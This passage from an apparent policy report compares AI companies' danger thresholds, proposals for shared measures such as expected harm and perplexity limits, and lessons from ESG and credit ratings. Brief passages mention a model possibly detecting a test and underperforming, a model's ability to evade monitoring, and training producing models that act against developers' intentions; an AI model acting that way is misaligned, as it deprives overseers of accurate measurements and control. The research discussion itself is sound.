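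These arguments support using compute as a first filter, and the EU comes closer to doing that than the American states do. In the EU, a provider can argue that its large model is harmless and should be left out of the class, and the Commission can add a small model that is dangerous. Small developers therefore cannot be sure that staying under 10^25 will keep them out. In the three states, a company cannot leave the frontier class by arguing that its model is harmless, and a model below 10^26 cannot put it in the class, however dangerous the model is. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

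## Attempts to give AI companies common thresholds and measures

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly agree on which dangers need a threshold, but they have no common way to tell when a model has reached one. Since 2025, the companies, their industry body and outside researchers have proposed several, ranging from a shared vocabulary to a single number that every company would report.

### Shared wording

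The companies began with vocabulary, which was easiest to negotiate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) covers the policies of the Forum's six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It finds growing agreement on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced hacking; and AI that acts against human intentions or rapidly improves itself. Every member's policy addresses at least two of these.

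The Forum also distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An *enabling capability threshold* marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without more safeguards. An *acceptable training or deployment threshold* determines whether the model, with those safeguards added, is safe enough to train further or release. The distinction is useful because two companies might agree that a model can help a novice make a weapon but disagree about whether its filters are good enough.

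The shared wording didn't set common numbers. The Frontier Model Forum gives tens of billions of dollars in damage as an example of severe harm, while OpenAI's definition starts at hundreds of billions, so a $50 billion cyberattack would count only under the first. The Forum also didn't settle whether to measure a model's added risk from a fixed date or against what competitors already offer, though it warns that the second method can lead to gradual "risk creep". Members could easily agree to this because none of them had to change a threshold.

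*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led group, compares five company frameworks with international standards for managing risk, mainly ISO 31000 and its counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 23894. Under the standards, an organisation should justify its criteria and connect test results to the severity and likelihood of harm. The company frameworks often leave both steps implicit, but they contain elements the standards lack, such as capability thresholds and stress tests by outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues recommend new standards that combine the strengths of both, with tiers that correspond to comparable levels of risk.

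This would be a merger, like the one that produced the Common Criteria, but AI changes faster than computer security did in the 1990s. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. An international standard that set particular thresholds could be out of date by the time it was published. A standard for how companies must justify and report their thresholds would last longer, but the thresholds would still differ as much as they do now.

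### Converting thresholds into expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest mapping so far between different companies' thresholds. It proposes minimum thresholds that all companies would share and measure in the same way, and that each could tighten but not loosen. It tries to set these minimums for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research.

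For hacking and biological weapons, their common unit is expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The total change in expected harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

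One of their categories is fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's business contacts. They assume 2 million attempts a year without AI, of which 17% succeed and cost $250,000 each, for a total loss of $85 billion a year. They then suppose that criminals have Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and make 15% more attempts. If 20% of those extra 300,000 attempts succeed, annual losses rise by $15 billion.

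This figure covers only the extra attempts. If the existing fraudsters also used the model and their success rate rose from 17% to 20%, that would add another $15 billion. The general formula allows for this, but the published estimate doesn't include it.

Over ten types of attack, Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion in added harm per year if the public can use the model. They then adjust for how the company releases it:

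| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers are ranges because they depend on the attacker. For example, a government's hackers are more likely than a petty criminal to get through vetting.

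This conversion puts OpenAI's hacking thresholds, which describe abilities, into the same terms as Google's, which refers to expected harm. It also credits a company for better safeguards, which a capability threshold alone doesn't do. Anterola and colleagues use a reference point of $1 billion, the figure for property damage in the American state laws. To stay below it, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. The comparison is loose because the laws' figure applies to damage from a single incident, while the estimate covers a year of mostly small crimes.

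Anterola and colleagues estimated most of the inputs themselves. The main exception is the baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, which comes from an outside study with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among the ten types of attack and chose the release multipliers without measurements.

Their conclusion about public release holds up fairly well. Even with the lowest baseline, the added harm is $13.6 billion. They assume AI gives defenders no help, but $43.1 billion would remain even if AI prevented half of the added harm from common, low-skill crime. The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker, because the added harm would exceed $1 billion if the true multipliers were a little over three times as high as estimated.

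### A floor for hacking

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed floor for hacking on a test rather than on these dollar figures. In the test, a model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It crosses the lowest level of the floor if it completes the whole attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, each with the same computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

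Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.56. A model with a true rate at the bottom of that interval would succeed two or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model at the top would succeed two or fewer times just as rarely. The interval for Mythos Preview is about 0.26 to 0.88, so the two overlap a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its interval still extends to 0.31, so a model with considerable ability could miss the floor by bad luck.

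Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of attempts fixed in advance. They also want to fix the computing budget, because models do better on this test when they can use more computing power.

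In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold. The proposed common floor would have required both companies to respond.

However, the floor doesn't match the harm estimates well. By those estimates, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm through more common crimes, about fifty times the reference point. The floor marks the point where a model gains a new ability, not where expected harm becomes too high. That is reasonable for a capability threshold, but it means the common unit had little effect on where the threshold was set. The lowest step also cannot distinguish between models that have all crossed it. Anterola and colleagues describe higher steps, for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems, but don't give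 them equally precise cut-points.

### Why biology has no floor yet

The three companies' wording is most alike in biology, yet this is where Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor.

An attacker has to get through several stages, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a project has only two stages, and planning has a 50% chance of success while practical work has a 2% chance. The overall chance is 1%. AI that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance to 2%, and so would AI that raised the chance at the practical stage from 2% to 4%. A test that measured only planning would miss the second kind of help. Existing tests are strongest on knowledge and weakest on the late, practical stages.

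Researchers can check estimates of cybercrime against real losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check estimates of how often they would succeed.

A series of trials by Anthropic comes closest to testing the whole process. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of participants without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators found Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

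To set a floor, Anterola and colleagues would need experts to estimate how much AI helps at each practical stage, with a range for each estimate. A simulation could then combine the ranges. No one has published such estimates that several companies accept, and until someone does, a common wording for the threshold will not make the companies' models much easier to compare.

### A floor for the pace of AI research

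For AI that does AI research, Anterola and colleagues set the minimum threshold at AI progress that is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They use speed rather than expected harm because nobody can yet model how the harm would come about.

They derived the floor from OpenAI's Critical threshold and argue that it is equivalent to Anthropic's threshold of double speed, because both produce an extra year of progress. A year at double speed produces two years' worth, and three months at five times the speed produces 15 months' worth. But the thresholds are not interchangeable, since a company whose progress stayed at double speed for a decade would cross Anthropic's threshold and never reach the floor. The floor can be this lenient because companies can set stricter thresholds of their own.

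To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their example uses Anthropic's own version of the index:

| Period | Gain | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 points | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 points | 134 | 43.6 |

Mythos Preview arrived at 2.7 times the baseline pace, which was not enough to cross the threshold. It scored 161 and would have needed about 175.

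The result depends heavily on the baseline, though. The research group Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and nearly all of the baseline period above comes after that. If Anthropic's models sped up by the same factor at that point, the earlier baseline would be about 8.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview would have arrived at 5.1 times that pace, just over the floor. This calculation is rough because Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks from Epoch's. But Anterola and colleagues leave open whether the baseline should cover 2018 to 2024 or only 2024, and that choice could decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

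A company could also lower its measured pace by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 90 days later, its measured pace would have been 1.6 times the baseline, even though the company would have had the model the whole time. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available internally, but outsiders would need an audit to learn it. The index also can't show whether AI caused an acceleration or the company bought more chips.

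A crosswalk like this needs frequent updates because companies keep revising their frameworks. The paper appeared on July 20, 2026, but uses Google's framework from September 2025, which doesn't include the lower levels Google added in April 2026. Anthropic also revised its policy in July.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to discuss when they should all slow down. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called on governments to develop common ways to measure progress toward AI that improves itself, and to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Lehane said that OpenAI would meanwhile work on standards with other companies, with or without government support.

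That September post didn't name a measure. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one called perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

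In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of writing. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next in a document. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

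Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's published figures start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and drop below 0.8 for the most recent models. These must be logarithms, because perplexity can't be less than 1, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also calls the measure log-perplexity. If they are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to a little over 45%. Over the course of this seemingly small improvement, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and results on open mathematics problems. A difference of a few hundredths could therefore matter a lot, so a limit would need a precise number.

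Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a threshold because it reflects gains in training efficiency. Companies can also measure it before they finish training a model. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, though it predicted the word no better. Companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens and testing on the same text. But OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which it has good reason to keep private, and a public text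 would not work well because it might end up in models' training data. The best solution is probably for a neutral tester to keep a text secret and run every company's model on it.

On November 30, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI put the idea in broader terms in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

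### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit," 2026).

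First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets feedback on its results. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

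Second, companies could raise a model's loss without making the model worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose such a model has a loss of 20 on the 1 token in 200 that contains a Z, and 0.78 on the rest. Its average loss is then 0.88. On OpenAI's scale, that increase would take the model almost halfway back to GPT-3.5, although its users would hardly notice the difference.

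Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those built on base models of equal perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most cut the pace of progress roughly in half. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, since companies under a limit would have more reason to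 improve their models in other ways.

Pachocki had already acknowledged several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress that happens outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and could form part of a larger set of rules. This seems right. Perplexity would work well as an early filter, much like compute, but would not become outdated as easily. A low loss is a good sign that a powerful model is coming, but a model with a high loss may still be powerful.

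Kaplan proposes tracking three more measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Combining the four measures into one score would require someone to choose weights, as with the agent scales. Companies could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each measure and stopping when a model reached any one limit. The o3 model would then have reached the limit on overall ability even if its loss was acceptable.

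This is an early stage of negotiation, one of the four paths to compatibility. Katz and Shapiro would expect leading firms to resist comparison, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures that make comparison easier for their rivals. Each may expect to gain more from a limit that applies to everyone than it loses by sharing the figures. The two companies have not yet agreed on a measure, a text to test on or a number.

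### Counting the work instead of the model

Companies could also pace development by limiting how much computing power they spend on making models more capable. This would avoid the problems of scoring a model, but it would need a definition of "capabilities activities", the computing work that counts toward the limit.

Pretraining a larger model would clearly count, and monitoring an existing model for misbehaviour would not, but a lot of work serves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to check its own reasoning might make it more honest and also better at mathematics. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities might use the results to improve it. If the definition depended on a project's purpose, companies would have a reason to describe mixed projects as safety work, much as carmakers have a reason to describe a feature as Level 2. If it covered everything that could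 make a model more capable, it would also limit some of the safety research that the slowdown was meant to allow time for.

This kind of limit is harder to check than a compute threshold for a single model, because an inspector would need to see what each job on the company's computers was for as well as how many operations it used.

### Who could make a standard stick

OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. Appia aims to let a customer or regulator in one country rely on an assessment made in another.

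This addresses the problem of trust in foreign evaluators that remained after the Common Criteria merger. It can work only if assessors describe their tests in enough detail for others to judge them. OpenAI wants reports to state which system the assessors tested, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. With these details, a reader could at least tell whether two scores came from similar tests, but not where a threshold should be. Appia also has no power to make a company use its criteria.

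The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is in a better position to run the same tests on several companies' models. It could, for example, keep the secret text for measuring perplexity. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have already tested OpenAI's models, and OpenAI credits their work with improving its systems. But participation is voluntary, and Congress would have to give CAISI or another regulator the authority to impose a common floor. OpenAI supports a stronger CAISI and mandatory national rules, but it wants the rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable models.

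ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission negotiate AI standards through a joint committee, in which OpenAI takes part. An international standard is useful because laws and contracts in many countries can refer to it, as they did with J3016. Reaching consensus is slow, so the committee is better suited to deciding how companies should report a test than to choosing the score that triggers a pause.

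The White House has set the nearest deadlines. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

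This falls between negotiation and imposition, because the companies agreed to the commitments but a government can pressure them in ways a standards committee cannot. The deadlines are in an awkward order, with the auditors due a month before the minimum standards. Those standards also concern internal controls, such as who inside a company can stop a risky project, and companies could adopt the same controls and still keep different danger thresholds. The standards would affect the thresholds more if they required every company to run the same tests and give its auditor the full results.

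## Whether differing scales let companies choose the lenient one

When companies use different danger thresholds, a company whose model would cross one has a reason to prefer another. Anterola and colleagues warn that this could start a race to the bottom. Because outsiders can't compare the thresholds, a company can release a model quickly and still claim to be about as careful as its competitors. Those competitors then face pressure to loosen their own thresholds, since strict ones slow them down and earn them little credit.

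The companies see the problem too. Google has said its framework will effectively reduce the risk to society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem".

### When loosening pays

Suppose two companies each choose a strict or a lenient threshold, and the lenient threshold lets a company release its model sooner. The table shows a company's profit in invented units.

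| | Rival is strict | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Company is strict | 10 | 7 |
| Company is lenient | 12 | 9 |

A company earns 2 more by being lenient, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end up lenient and earn 9 each, although each would earn 10 if both stayed strict.

Now suppose that customers and regulators punish a company when they notice its threshold is lenient, which lowers its payoff by 3. If they always notice, the company no longer gains from being lenient. If they notice half the time, the expected loss is only 1.5, so the company still gains. It gains whenever they notice less than two-thirds of the time. Scales that nobody can compare make leniency harder to notice, so having many of them could encourage a race. But a single scale would do little to stop the race if companies rated themselves on it and nobody checked.

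*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several economic models of such races, including one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when they can hide what their systems can do. This fits the argument about incomparable thresholds, though the model is about hidden abilities rather than scales.

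*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a laboratory AI race in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies may behave differently from laboratory players, but the result suggests watching the companies that are trying to catch up, since they may be the first to loosen their standards.

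*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that some safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards to match a rival's. Suppose three companies block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a similar model that blocks 60%. Each of the three could argue that dropping to 60% would add little danger, because attackers can already use the fourth company's model.

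The argument may be correct each time, and a company that ignored it might lose customers without making anyone safer. But the company that wants to loosen its safeguards also decides whether the rival's model is similar, and without a common measure it is hard to prove that company wrong.

### Choosing a scale and writing one

A company that picks an existing scale can be no more lenient than the most lenient one available. Developers of AI agents can already choose the more lenient scale. The overnight coding agent described earlier is L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but L2 on Mirsky's, so a developer who wanted it to sound closely supervised could quote the L2. This does little harm as long as no duties depend on the level.

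A company that writes its own thresholds has no such limit, and it can rewrite them as its models get close. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe two revisions that weakened earlier commitments:

- xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.
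- Google's framework once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 replaced this with "historical rates" and no number. It also allowed Google to justify a release by comparing the added risk with competitors' models.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The order of events at xAI looks bad, but it doesn't prove a motive, since the company may have decided its draft thresholds were badly set. Neither company switched to a more lenient scale written by someone else.

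Companies don't always write lenient rules for themselves. OpenAI's own definitions put Astra in the top tier, which delayed its release, and Google added lower thresholds in April 2026. A company can also avoid choosing a scale by publishing nothing. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised frameworks at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not published them. A comparison of published thresholds would miss these companies.

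### Sustainability ratings: different scales, little shopping

Nobody has enough data on AI thresholds to measure how much differing scales weaken them. Financial ratings have existed for longer, and researchers can compare thousands of them.

Several agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and investors use the ratings to choose shares and funds. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means two sets of ratings move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Different agencies' credit ratings correlate at about 0.99.

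To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. With these estimates they could reproduce the agencies' overall ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, and could divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might count a firm's lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
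- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate labour practices, but one counts how many workers leave and the other counts court cases.
- Weighting accounted for only 6%. Two agencies might agree on every score but disagree about how much each category matters.

If labour practices make up half of a firm's overall rating, and one agency scores them at 80 and another at 40, the overall ratings differ by 20 points even if the agencies agree on everything else. Agreeing on weights would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

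Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect, in which an agency that gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores.

Even so, Berg and colleagues don't think companies shop for lenient ESG ratings, because the investors who use the ratings pay for them. So scales can differ a great deal without becoming lenient, as long as the companies being rated don't control them. The disagreement does harm in other ways, because firms get mixed signals about what to improve, and a chief executive can work on the items in one rating while neglecting other problems.

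### Credit ratings: one scale, looser standards

Credit ratings are close to the opposite case. The agencies use nearly the same scale, from AAA down to D, but the borrowers they rate usually pay them.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. If competition improves ratings, the two older agencies' ratings should have been better where Fitch grew most.

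The older agencies did worse as Fitch's share grew, giving higher ratings. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, their ratings went up by an average of about a fifth of a step, equivalent to one firm in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. With controls for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics, the increase was equivalent to about one firm in nine moving up a step. For individual bonds, it was equivalent to one bond in 17.

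The ratings also became less informative. One test compared defaults within three years among firms in the lower, "speculative" part of the scale and firms in the upper part. The lower-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely to default where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one.

Becker and Milbourn tested several other explanations. Firms' accounts predicted defaults as well as before in the industries where Fitch was strong, so defaults had not become harder to foresee. Firms could not have hidden bad ratings from the older agencies, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays. They think the most likely explanation is that a reputation for accuracy is worth less to an agency when competition cuts its future profits.

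Other research makes the result less certain. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) retested it, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. So competition may have loosened some ratings, but it doesn't always do so.

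### Shopping for a rating and matching a rival

The evidence is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds and sell claims on them in slices called tranches. Holders of the safest tranches get paid first, and most of these tranches had AAA ratings before the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested two explanations for why so many of these ratings were wrong. In rating shopping, the agencies keep to their standards, but the bank that creates a CDO asks several of them for ratings and publishes only the best ones. In rating catering, an agency loosens its standards to match a more lenient competitor.

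Griffin and colleagues found that, in a sample of 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If issuers had only been shopping for the more lenient agency, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because they had satisfied both agencies.

They then examined 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies differed by 30% on average in their estimates of how likely the underlying loans were to default, yet nearly always gave AAA ratings to the same tranches. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient by the same amount, Moody's adjusted upward by 3.5%. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, so they probably did not reflect good information that the models lacked.

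*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found some evidence of shopping in a broader set of securities, where tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues object that the data for this kind of comparison ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Probably issuers shopped for ratings and agencies also matched their rivals, since an agency has little reason to match a rival unless its customers can leave.

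The adjustments are the most worrying part for AI. The rating agencies loosened their standards without changing the scale, so an AAA rating looked the same as before. A shared definition of OpenAI's Critical level would still let companies do this, since so much depends on how a company reads the word "many".

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI company usually writes its own scale, runs most of the tests and decides the result, rather than buying a rating from an agency that also rates its competitors. It therefore has no need to shop around for a lenient rating, and no outside agency has a reputation to protect by rating it accurately.

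Errors in AI ratings are also harder to find than errors in bond ratings. Investors can check a bond's rating against its market price and, later, against whether the bond defaults. AI thresholds mostly concern disasters that have never happened. If a model rated below a biology threshold causes no epidemic, the rating may have been right, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model.

Competition among raters has worked better in some other fields. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market, and that competition also helped among analysts who forecast companies' results. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. AI thresholds have neither advantage, so the credit-rating evidence may understate the danger that they will be loosened.

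The three sources of disagreement among ESG ratings also appear in AI thresholds:

| Source | Example in AI | How easily outsiders can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI and Google have thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic's policy has none | Easily, by reading the policies |
| Measurement | OpenAI's High threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, and Google's depends on expected harm | Only with test results and estimates of harm |
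| Weighting | Google's version 3.0 balances "safety with innovation" but gives no method | Hardly at all |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but said the right threshold was "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category.

A company can more easily be lenient without anyone noticing when it decides how to measure risk, especially when it chooses a baseline. GovAI lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they measure against a world without modern AI or against the riskiest models already available. A company could switch from the first to the second without changing the wording of its threshold.

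The shares that Berg and colleagues calculated can't be applied directly to AI. The researchers could estimate each agency's weights because each had rated hundreds of firms, but an AI company makes only a few major release decisions a year, too few for an outsider to work out how it weighs safety against other things. Weighting may therefore matter more in AI than in ESG ratings.

### Scoring every framework with one rubric

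Even if companies won't adopt common thresholds, an outsider can judge all their frameworks by the same criteria. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The table shows four of the companies, the median of all twelve, and the score a company would get by adopting the best practice on every criterion.

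| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative, because at least one company has already made each of the commitments behind the higher score. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy familiar arrangements such as risk committees and internal audits.

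The ranking of the top companies depends on how the areas are weighted. Stelling and colleagues give each of the four areas 25%. If governance counted for 15% and the other three shared the rest equally, OpenAI would score 33.0% and Anthropic 32.3%. Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because they are based on a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

A common rubric shows which companies make specific promises, who can overrule a release and whether outsiders check the safeguards, but not whose thresholds are stricter. Suppose one company adds safeguards when its model matches 30% of biology experts, and another waits until its model matches 90%. If both describe their thresholds equally clearly, they get the same score for clarity, although the second company accepts much more risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds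 too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

Rubrics can multiply as scales do. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because they score only the written frameworks while others also count things like safety research. A company could advertise whichever score it preferred. The scorers are also not always independent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

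Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, suggests improving ESG ratings by standardising what firms disclose while leaving raters free to interpret it. AI companies could similarly report their models' scores on the same tests, along with the score at which they would add safeguards. OpenAI has set that score at 31% on one test of virology problems. If a competitor published 50%, anyone could see which company was stricter on that test. Neither would have to adopt the other's threshold, as they would under a common floor. This would work only if the companies ran the test in the same way, and they would have to replace it once every new model passed.

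### The case for several schemes

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ESG ratings themselves. They argue that this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that firms could learn to manipulate, and would discourage research on better ones. They also find that the existing ratings contain useful information, especially about stock returns, even though they disagree with each other. Fixing a scale early caused a problem in driving automation, where lawmakers adopted an awkward line between Levels 2 and 3.

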